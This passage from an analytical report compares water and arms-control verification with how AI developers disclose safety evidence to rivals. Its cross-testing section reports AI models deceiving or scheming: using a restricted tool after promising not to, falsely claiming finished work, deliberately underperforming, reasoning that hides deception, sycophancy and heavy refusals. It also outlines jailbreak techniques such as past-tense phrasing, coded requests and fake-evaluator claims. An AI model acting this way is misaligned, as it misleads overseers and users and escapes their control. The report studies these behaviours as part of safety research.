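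The expert panel's experience shows how these conditions can fail. The panel knew which of the documents it had requested never arrived, so by Grossman's logic it should have assumed the worst about all of them. But some of those documents may not have existed yet, and a government may keep a cost study secret for commercial reasons. A fair reader would become more suspicious about the missing documents without treating their absence as proof.

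Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only part of the data. If a salesman has ten test results and the buyer has time for three, the salesman shows the best three, and a sensible buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those. A panel of ten people had a year to review more than 150 studies. Ethiopia didn't choose which ones the panel read most closely, so it had less control than Milgrom's salesman. Still, sharing a large number of documents doesn't show that an author has been open.

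Grossman argued that a warranty can substitute for proof of quality when nobody can check quality but everyone can see a failure. A carmaker can't easily prove that an engine is well built, but it can promise to pay if the engine breaks down. A full warranty pays the difference between what a working car and a broken one are worth to the buyer, so the buyer no longer needs to care about the engine's quality. That promise would be expensive for a maker of bad engines.

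Ethiopia could in principle have offered a similar warranty, such as a payment for each billion cubic metres that the flow at the border fell short of an agreed volume in a drought. Sudan's gauge would show any shortfall. But a warranty needs a court to enforce it, and Ethiopia rejected binding arbitration in 2020. Grossman also assumed that the buyer can't affect whether the product fails, whereas the harm a drought does to Egypt depends partly on how Egypt has run its reservoir at Aswan. Where neither proof nor a warranty is possible, good sellers have no way to distinguish themselves from bad ones.

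### What one report is worth

In a hypothetical case, a rival thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The owner of a safe system always publishes a reassuring report, and the owner of an unsafe one does so 90 per cent of the time.

Of 1,000 such owners, all 500 safe ones would publish the report, and so would 450 of the 500 unsafe ones. Of those 950 reports, 500 would be true, so reading one should raise a rival's confidence that the owner is safe from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent.

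The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' rule, multiplies the odds of safety by a ratio:

*odds after reading = odds before × (chance that a safe owner sends the report ÷ chance that an unsafe owner sends it)*

Here the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, so the report barely raises confidence. A longer or better-written report helps only if unsafe owners would find it harder to produce. If every unsafe owner could produce it too, the ratio would be 1 and confidence would stay at 50 per cent.

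Suppose an inspection is added that catches 70 per cent of the false reports and never faults a safe owner. It exposes 315 of the 450 unsafe owners and misses 135. Of the 635 owners who pass, 500 are safe, so the rival's confidence rises to about 79 per cent. Even this imperfect inspection raises the rival's confidence by nearly ten times as much as the report did.

A more hostile rival is harder to persuade. If it starts 20 per cent confident, the report raises its confidence to 22 per cent and the inspection raises it to 48. How confident a rival needs to be depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. If trusting an unsafe owner is four times as harmful as distrusting a safe one, the rival should require 80 per cent confidence, and even the rival that began at 50 per cent would fall just short after the inspection.

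A second inspection would raise that rival's confidence to about 93 per cent, but only if its chance of catching an unsafe owner didn't depend on what the first one had missed. Inspectors who return to the same building with the same checklist will mostly miss the same things. Even if nobody lied, confidence would fall from 79 per cent to 71 over the following year if one safe owner in ten became unsafe, so a rival would want monitoring as well as a visit.

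### The danger of letting inspectors in

In arms control, honest states have often kept inspectors out, although on these figures an honest owner should welcome them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that these states had a good reason, because monitoring that is good enough to reassure the other side may also help it attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns where its gates and guards are.

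In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to stop it. Suppose that in any period secret arming succeeds with probability λ, and that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded with probability τ. Let *S* be the most that a deal can offer the first state as a reward for good behaviour, *G* what it would gain from having the new weapons, and *k* the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount that the model puts on future gains, a deal can deter cheating if

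*(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k*

The left side is the reward the cheat expects to lose, because the deal ends if the weapons appear or if monitors catch the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the monitors must catch at least a third of attempts. If the state can arm faster, with a 20 per cent chance in each period, they must catch about 88 per cent.

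Coe and Vaynman call that minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, beyond which the watching state would do better to use what it has learned and attack. The two states can agree to inspections if the minimum is below the maximum. Otherwise, no amount of inspection will satisfy both, even if the suspected state has nothing to hide. They can avoid this problem only where one side can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, Britain, France and the other great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft.

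Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes were continuing and relied almost entirely on presumption. They took Iraq's secrecy as a sign that it was hiding weapons programmes, much as Grossman's buyer assumes the worst about an unlabelled box. But Saddam had a reason for withholding information that Grossman's apple seller doesn't have, and the misunderstanding contributed to a war.

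On live television in June 2013, Egyptian politicians discussed sabotaging Ethiopia's dam, so Ethiopia has a legitimate reason to be careful with some documents. Drawings of the gate controls or a survey of the weakest rock under the wall would help a saboteur. Ethiopia might also fear that Egypt would put intelligence officers in any permanent office at the site.

But the records that Egypt most needs are among the least dangerous to share. Knowing how much water the dam released yesterday doesn't help anyone break a gate, and satellites already show roughly how full the reservoir is. Transparency about daily releases therefore poses little security risk. Transparency about the foundations poses much more, and the foundations matter more to Sudan's safety than to Egypt's water supply. Ethiopia gave the panel stability calculations but has never routinely given Egypt release records, which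 is nearly the reverse of what a government worried about sabotage should do.

The risk of sabotage probably doesn't explain why Egypt has no monitoring. Ethiopia objected on grounds of sovereignty. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that two states will always find a deal if monitoring carries no military risk. That is too optimistic for the Nile, where the parties can't agree on what would count as a violation.

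### The Indus Waters Treaty

After nine years of negotiation, India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty, a bargain Egypt might envy, in Karachi on 19 September 1960, with the World Bank's help. Pakistan received the three western rivers and roughly 80 per cent of the basin's water (King's Global Affairs, *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance*, 2026). India received the three eastern rivers and kept defined rights to irrigate, generate power and store water on the western ones, upstream of Pakistan.

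The treaty's text combines design documents with ways to check them. India must send Pakistan specified information about a new hydroelectric plant on the western rivers at least six months before it begins work in the river, and Pakistan has three months to object. Every month, each country sends the other its daily figures for river flows and reservoir releases. Each also appoints a commissioner, who can ask for a prompt tour of a site. If the two commissioners can't settle a technical difference, a neutral expert (a highly qualified engineer from outside) can decide it, and some other disputes go to a court of arbitration.

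The treaty also limits the designs. A power plant on the western rivers may have only as much working storage, or *pondage*, as its turbines need to follow demand over a day or a week, and engineers must place its gates and intakes as high as sound design allows. A dam built this way can't hold back much water, whatever its owner intends. Pakistan can therefore learn far more from the drawings than Egypt could from Ethiopia's, because a small reservoir prevents some of what an operating rule would have to forbid.

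Pakistan used these provisions against the Baglihar Dam, which India was building on the Chenab River in the part of Kashmir it administers. Pakistan objected that the dam would store too much water, and that the large gates in its spillway would let India hold back water or release it suddenly. India answered that the gates were needed to pass floods and silt safely. Years of talks failed, and in 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert. The bank chose Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer.

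Lafitte gave his decision in February 2007. India had designed the dam with 37.5 million cubic metres of pondage, while Pakistan calculated that the treaty allowed 6.22 million. He set the limit at 32.56 million. He accepted the gates, but told India to raise the turbine intake by three metres and lower the top of the dam by 1.5 metres. The decision favoured India on the points that mattered most to it, but Pakistan still got changes to a dam that was already well advanced.

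The Baglihar quarrel involved far less water than the one over Ethiopia's dam. The Chenab, running at 1,000 cubic metres a second, would fill Baglihar's permitted pondage in about nine hours. The usable storage behind Ethiopia's dam is about 1,800 times as large.

Lafitte's ruling didn't end the arguments about how India ran the dam. When India first filled the reservoir in 2008, Pakistan complained that India had cut the river below the minimum flow the treaty requires during filling. The two commissioners closed the matter in 2010. The treaty gave them a specific number for the minimum flow to argue about, which Egypt did not have in July 2020.

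Checking let India and Pakistan manage a river through two major wars without trusting each other. On 22 April 2025, militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, and the next day India placed the treaty "in abeyance". That decision had little to do with water. The Week's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), an opinion article, describes the suspension as a signal that India won't separate cooperation from terrorism, though it adds that India wants to make more use of the western rivers.

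IANS's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism* (2026) reported in June that India would keep the treaty suspended until Pakistan completely stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. India had also dismissed as "null and void" an arbitration award of 15 May 2026 on maximum pondage, the same quantity that Lafitte had settled at Baglihar. India repeated its position at the United Nations in July, according to IANS's *Indus Treaty to remain in abeyance until cross-border terror ends* (2026). The treaty provides for modification or termination but doesn't mention abeyance. Naho Mirumachi, who studies shared rivers at King's College London, argues that it is legally still in place, which helps Pakistan in court, although India doesn't accept the court's authority.

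After this, Egypt's demand for a binding treaty looks less like a complete answer. An upstream country can stop sending data and receiving inspectors overnight, but rebuilding its dams takes longer. The Week's article lists the practical difficulty of diverting water among the limits on India's policy, and the reservoirs that Pakistan insisted on keeping small are still small. India is trying to change its infrastructure too. In June, Pakistan accused it of seeking to "weaponise water" with a tunnel from the Chenab to the Beas, an eastern river, and a plan to flush silt from another dam.

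### Declarations about biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to disclosure without verification. It bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed instead to exchange yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities, in order to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" (quoted in CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, 2025).

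Participation has improved but is still patchy. CBW Events counted 106 declarations in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025, when the convention had 189 members. (SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counts 190 after two countries joined in 2025.) Even in 2024, about two-fifths of the members submitted no declaration. Each country decides whether to make its declaration public. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues found doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and little analysis of what they contain.

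Silence doesn't always look bad. Governments mostly don't suspect the seventy or so countries that declare nothing, because a small health ministry may lack the staff to fill in the forms.

A country that violates the convention may also file declarations, as the Soviet Union did. It had helped draft the convention and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. Soon after signing, it began a huge secret expansion of its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. When the yearly declarations began in 1987, the Soviet Union submitted them but left out the weapons work. Because the largest violator filed declarations and many innocent countries did not, neither a declaration nor its absence was a good guide to who had weapons.

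Other kinds of evidence exposed the programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's work. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw equipment that didn't fit their hosts' peaceful explanations. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Two years later a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a map of the Sverdlovsk victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat could hardly explain.

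The declarations began more than a decade after the Soviet programme did, and nobody designed them to test compliance, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to catch it. CBW Events notes broad agreement that they still aren't detailed enough to test compliance. More detail might help, but it might also lead fewer countries to take part.

The members are discussing stronger measures, with little success. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, their working group's mandate includes compliance, verification and "possible legally binding measures". But the members' meeting in December 2025 could not adopt its programme of work, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

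### What unchecked documents can still do

A false claim can embarrass its author if it is specific enough to check. Satellite images contradicted Ethiopia's figure for the 2021 filling, but no image could have disproved a promise to avoid "significant harm". A suspicious reader should therefore value documents that contain numbers, places and dates over those that offer assurances, and should notice when an author who could be precise chooses not to be. But the threat of exposure won't deter false claims if exposure takes as long as it did at Sverdlovsk, where the Soviet story that tainted meat had caused the anthrax outbreak lasted thirteen years.

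Documents also let a rival turn a general fear into questions that someone can answer. Pakistan feared that India would control the Chenab. Once India had supplied a design, Pakistan could dispute its 37.5 million cubic metres of pondage and the height of an intake, and an engineer could rule on both. He couldn't rule on whether India would misuse the gates in a war, so a rival that wins every technical dispute may still have its original fear.

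A government may also learn something by compiling its own declaration. CBW Events points out that the government has to find out which laboratories in its territory do relevant work, and that ministries that rarely speak to each other have to cooperate. This improves safety even if no rival believes the declaration.

Inspectors, above all, need documents to compare with what they find. Suppose an inspector counts six large fermenters in a vaccine factory. Vaccine factories use fermenters, so the number means little by itself. But if the government declared four, she knows something is wrong even before she learns what the other two are for. A precise declaration can also ease the conflict between transparency and security, because she can ask to see only the fermentation hall. It doesn't help her find a factory that the government left off the list, which is how the Soviet Union hid its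 weapons work.

If Egypt and Ethiopia ever agree on monitoring at the dam, their engineers will need the design documents from the start. A gauge there measures only the height of the water. To calculate how much water the dam releases, the engineers must also know how wide each gate is, how far it is open and how much water each turbine takes.

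## What safety evidence do AI developers show their rivals now?

An AI developer's safety evidence can reach a rival in several ways. The developer may publish it in a system card or a risk report. It may share it in confidence with other companies, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It may let a competitor test its model. Developers also file evidence with regulators, but those filings seldom reach anyone else.

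| Channel | Who decides what goes in | What a competing company sees | What a foreign government sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | The developer, subject to some legal minimums | The published text | The published text |
| Confidential exchange between companies | The company that shares | What other members share, if it is a member | Nothing, unless a company briefs it |
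| Tests by a competitor | The company running the tests | The model's answers to its questions | Whatever the companies publish |
| Filings with regulators | The law and the developer | Almost nothing | Filings made to its own regulators |

Only the public documents are open to every rival, including a Chinese company reading about an American model or the other way round.

### Inside a system card

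OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Its contents can be sorted into the same categories as the information about the dam (design, rules and records), plus a large one for test results.

Some of the card describes how OpenAI made and tested the model. In the section on *alignment*, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, OpenAI explains how its tests relate to the model's training. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised this section to clarify which tests it had built after training. This helps a wary reader because a model may do well on a test after training on something very similar, and a test that didn't exist during training can't have been part of it.

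The test results mostly compare Astra with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a short safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra acts more safely when someone asks it to help commit fraud or plan a violent attack while it is carrying out tasks. It also reported a "Pareto improvement" in answering requests, meaning that Astra became better both at handling unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones.

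A developer can show that a new model is safer than its last one without showing that it is safe enough to reassure a rival. Suppose the old model helped with 40 of every 1,000 harmful requests and the new one helps with 20 (invented figures). The developer can truthfully call the new model much safer, but a rival government may still consider 20 too many.

Anthropic offers a clearer example of a promise about operation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes them as configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

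Anthropic has built the safeguards and promises to keep them on Fable, the version that the public gets. Any rival can check, at least roughly, that the safeguards exist by asking Fable for something it ought to refuse. According to the card, there is also a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos. A foreign government would certainly ask whether such a version exists, and then who is using it and for what. Only Anthropic's access records and logs could fully answer the second question.

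The Astra material contains very little that corresponds to a dam's operating data. OpenAI took some of its challenging requests "from production", so it evidently searched records of real use for difficult cases and ran the new model on them, but readers see only the resulting score. Ethiopia would be doing the same if it took the worst flood in its river records, calculated how a new spillway would have handled it, and sent Egypt the result without the records.

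OpenAI was fairly frank about the limits of its results. In the September revision it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also expanded a section on metagaming, its term for when a model reasons in its written working about how someone will grade or reward it. A model that behaves well because it is thinking about the grader may behave differently when it believes there isn't one.

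Admissions like these make a document more believable, since a company that only wanted to look good would have left them out. But a rival can't tell from them what else OpenAI considered including. Length is another problem. Anthropic's card runs to more than 200 pages, and most readers will see only what the company put in its summary.

Both companies keep a dated list of changes, which Ethiopia did not offer as its dam's design changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, had a list of corrections by 11 June. Some charts had used the name Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic had also given the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on one test, and it flagged an earlier description of its safeguards for "frontier LLM development", or building advanced language models. A rival that downloaded the card on the first day would have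 had a slightly wrong text and could learn of the errors from the list. However, the list only covers changes to the document, and a developer can change a model or its safeguards without correcting the card.

### How much do developers leave out?

A group led from Stanford University publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of openness. For the 2025 edition, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored each company out of 100 on how much it disclosed about its main model, how it built the model, and how people use it.

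The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers added harder questions and new companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM doesn't make the most capable models and probably has fewer secrets that competitors want. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle.

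Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models after release and with what effects. The last of these is operating data, which Egypt also lacks about the dam. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their computing power secret, since the figure helps competitors estimate how a model was built. That reason applies less well to usage data, because disclosing how often a safeguard failed last month would embarrass a developer more than it would help anyone copy the model.

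The index measures whether a company publishes an answer, not whether the answer is right. A developer could score 95 and still be careless, or score 14 while running excellent tests in private, so a rival can't judge from the score how careful a developer is.

### What the law makes public

Until recently, American developers published system cards voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made part of this disclosure compulsory. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

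A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits *catastrophic risk*. The statute defines this roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

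The rule on removals addresses one of Milgrom's conditions for drawing conclusions from silence, because a rival should at least be able to see that something was removed.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California exempts these reports from its public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly anonymized summary of incidents, so a competitor may learn that incidents happened but not which developers reported them.

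The internal-use summaries would interest a rival government more than almost anything in a system card, because a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. They are also the information a developer would least want a rival to have.

The European Union's arrangement puts even more of the evidence into private filings. Its AI Act sets the legal duties, and companies can show they meet them by following the voluntary *code of practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter sends the European Commission's AI Office a framework, and then a detailed report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The code's deadlines for an initial report of a serious incident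 range from two days, if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, to fifteen days for some other harms.

Signatories share less with the public than with the AI Office. They promise to publish summaries of the framework and model reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. A competitor in Paris may therefore see only a summary of a safety argument that the AI Office holds in full. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies under this part of the AI Act, which gives them a reason to file honestly. That might give some reassurance to a foreign competitor that trusts the Commission, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government that regards the Commission itself as a rival.

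New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made it resemble California's law more closely. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

These laws also make lying more expensive. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes system cards slightly less like cheap talk and slightly more like Grossman's labelled apples. But the maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, or 0.2 per cent of the smallest revenue that makes a company a large developer, and someone has to discover that the statement is false. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September accepted further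 duties without this legal backing. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices.

### What companies tell each other in private

In March 2025, every member firm of the Frontier Model Forum signed a formal agreement to exchange sensitive information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers. Members can share weaknesses in models, such as a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. They can also share threats, such as signs that a group is trying to break in and steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as making biological weapons or attacking computer networks.

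In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had made their models safer. Members had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum's lawyers had to design the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

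The update gives no count of the items shared or of the members who shared them, so readers can't use it to check whether a particular company is contributing its fair share. Its claim that the companies cooperate well is ordinary disclosure by their own association.

There is good reason to expect companies to share jailbreaks honestly. A phrase that gets past the safeguards on one company's model may well get past another's, and a scandal at one company hurts them all, so in Crawford and Sobel's terms, the two sides want nearly the same thing. The recipient also doesn't have to trust the sender. An engineer at Google who receives a jailbreak from OpenAI can try it on Google's own model that afternoon.

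Information about capabilities is harder to share. If a developer warns its competitors that its next model can plan a cyberattack much better than the last one, it also tells them how far ahead it is. The competitors can't test a model that isn't out yet. A company might therefore share such a warning late or vaguely, and the others would have trouble telling whether it was being cautious or hiding something.

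The Forum planned to extend the exchange to companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In a later brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also described informal sharing with governments. A developer might tell an agency about a new ability or the early results of *red-teaming* (attacking one's own model to find its faults). This differs from incident reporting, which the Forum describes as one-way, typically from industry to an authority. Through informal sharing, a developer's home government may learn much that rival developers and governments don't know.

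### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to inspection by each running its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results together in late August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which paying customers' software uses to send questions to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions would also have blocked the tests. The testers could ask what they liked and read the answers. OpenAI could also read reasoning that the Claude models wrote before answering.

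This was verification by the definitions used for the dam, because the developer didn't choose the questions or grade the answers. But the developer controlled the tester's access to the model. SQ Magazine reported that Anthropic had earlier restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service.

OpenAI's tests fell into four groups. One group tested whether a model follows the deploying business's standing instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. In one version, the instructions contained a secret password, which Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 protected every time. On a multi-turn test with more varied conflicts, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the other models. There were also odd failures, such as an exchange in which Opus 4 recognised a trick for extracting a password and then revealed the password while explaining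 why it wouldn't respond.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for a total of roughly 1,200 attempts. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions in the past tense. A model that would refuse to give effective ways to promote racism might describe them all as history when asked which ways had been effective in the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted past-tense questions better but sometimes complied when the request was written in a simple code.

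The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the failed answers and concluded that most of the apparent gap came from mistakes by the grading program. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to keep out families with babies, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and reminded the landlord of fair-housing law, and the program marked this as a failure. OpenAI could have embarrassed its competitor by publishing the raw scores alone, without misstating any number. Explaining the grading errors as well counts in the report's favour.

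In another test, the model had instructions to act as a mathematics tutor and never give away the answer. In the most successful attack, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor who was evaluating the teaching. This worked on six of the seven model set-ups.

Which model did better on *hallucination*, where a model states something false as fact, depends on whether a model should answer when it is unsure, and that may vary with the use. On questions about real people and other facts, without the ability to look anything up, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time, so they made few false statements. On the test about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more things up. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

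Last, OpenAI tested for *scheming*, by which it meant behaviour such as lying, deliberately doing badly on a test, or cheating to reach a goal. It had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. In one, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool and then finds that the tool would give a much better result. In another, it faces an impossible programming task and may falsely report that it has finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times on each model, for a total of 1,300 runs per model.

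Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than with it off, and about as much as o4-mini. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. It also found that o3's written reasoning was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4's tended to avoid such language even when the model went on to deceive. This difference matters for catching deceptive models by reading their reasoning.

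Anthropic's findings about OpenAI's models were also mixed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* instead reported that both o3 and o4-mini were roughly in line with Anthropic's own models, and raised the concern about misuse only for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The two articles may describe different tests. Anthropic also found that every model except o3 was sometimes *sycophantic*, agreeing with users to please them.

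### What the tests could not reach

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking. It had built many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, then ran the same prompts on Claude. It thought this might explain part of Claude's lead on conflicting instructions. The scheming scenarios were also mostly aimed at OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. A competitor's test is therefore better at finding faults that the two companies share than faults found only in the other company's models.

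The exchange was useful because some of Anthropic's tests covered situations that OpenAI hadn't focused on, including whistleblowing and a category called "Bizarre Behavior". OpenAI wrote that the results further confirmed that its models behaved well in unfamiliar settings. It also accepted that Anthropic had found areas where the models needed to improve.

Access through an API doesn't include a model's training data or its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Neither company could see how people were using the other's models or how often the ordinary safeguards failed in practice. Because the companies had relaxed some of those safeguards, the tests didn't measure the protection customers would have. The models were also already public, so a competitor would have learned nothing from the tests about what another company was doing with an unreleased model.

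The results also went out of date quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had tested models they were about to replace. The companies ran the tests before OpenAI launched GPT-5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1, according to SQ Magazine, and both newer models were out by the time the companies published the findings. The Baglihar expert in Kashmir, by contrast, ruled on a dam that would still be there in fifty years.

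OpenAI presented the exercise as a pilot and wrote about making "future iterations" easier, but as of late 2026 the two companies don't appear to have published a second round. Cooperation has moved towards shared standards. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the plan as an industry-run organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers.

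Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their AI safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The group could make cross-testing routine, or it could produce only common paperwork. The 2025 exercise needed only two willing companies and a public API, so the lack of a published follow-up probably reflects priorities more than practical obstacles.

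### What governments tell each other

Friendly governments have tested some models together. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. Exchanges between the United States and China are much more limited.

The US and Chinese governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch another round, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By 24 September, they had held a session. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it their first AI dialogue, presumably meaning the first of the new series. On 21 September, an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security was still only an American proposal, according to ABC News'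 *Bessent* (2026).

The United States and China reached an agreement later that week, when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the announcements, in which both governments say they have established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and have agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The wording is nearly identical, except that the Americans, following President Trump's preference, call the technology "super intelligence". This similarity has some value, since Egypt and Ethiopia seldom described a meeting in the same way. The United States and China also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

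The exchange of safety evidence itself is less advanced. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a meeting in Shenzhen the following week, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an expectation, not an agreement, and it concerned methods rather than results. If Chinese officials explain how they test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, American officials can use the same method, but they won't learn how any Chinese model performed.

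Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can test those models without asking the developers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The leading American developers keep their weights secret, so Chinese officials who want to check an American system card have to use whatever access they can get. China's position is therefore closer to Egypt's than America's is, although American officials often speak as if the reverse were true.

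Chow reported that former American officials defend the talks as a source of valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to put to sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says in the talks. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty with inspectors. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

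The incident channel could carry reports of what a model has actually done, which system cards mostly lack. Like a warning from Ethiopia that a large release of water was on its way, an alert would depend on the sender deciding to send it. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, an official who kept quiet about an embarrassing incident could later say it hadn't seemed serious enough to report.

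## What can a rival not learn from an AI developer's documents?

Ethiopia's blueprints showed Egypt the most water the dam could ever hold, but a system card doesn't show a rival the most harm a model could do. Most capability test results give only a lower bound. A model that passes a test of biological knowledge can do at least what the test required, and perhaps much more.

The other kinds of evidence don't match perfectly either:

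| Evidence about the dam | Nearest equivalent in AI | What a rival still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | System card | The most the model could do |
| Operating rules | Safety policy | Whether the developer will keep to it under pressure |
| Release records | Usage logs | How people use the model, because developers keep the logs |
| Satellite images | Tests of a public model | What the developer's unreleased models can do |

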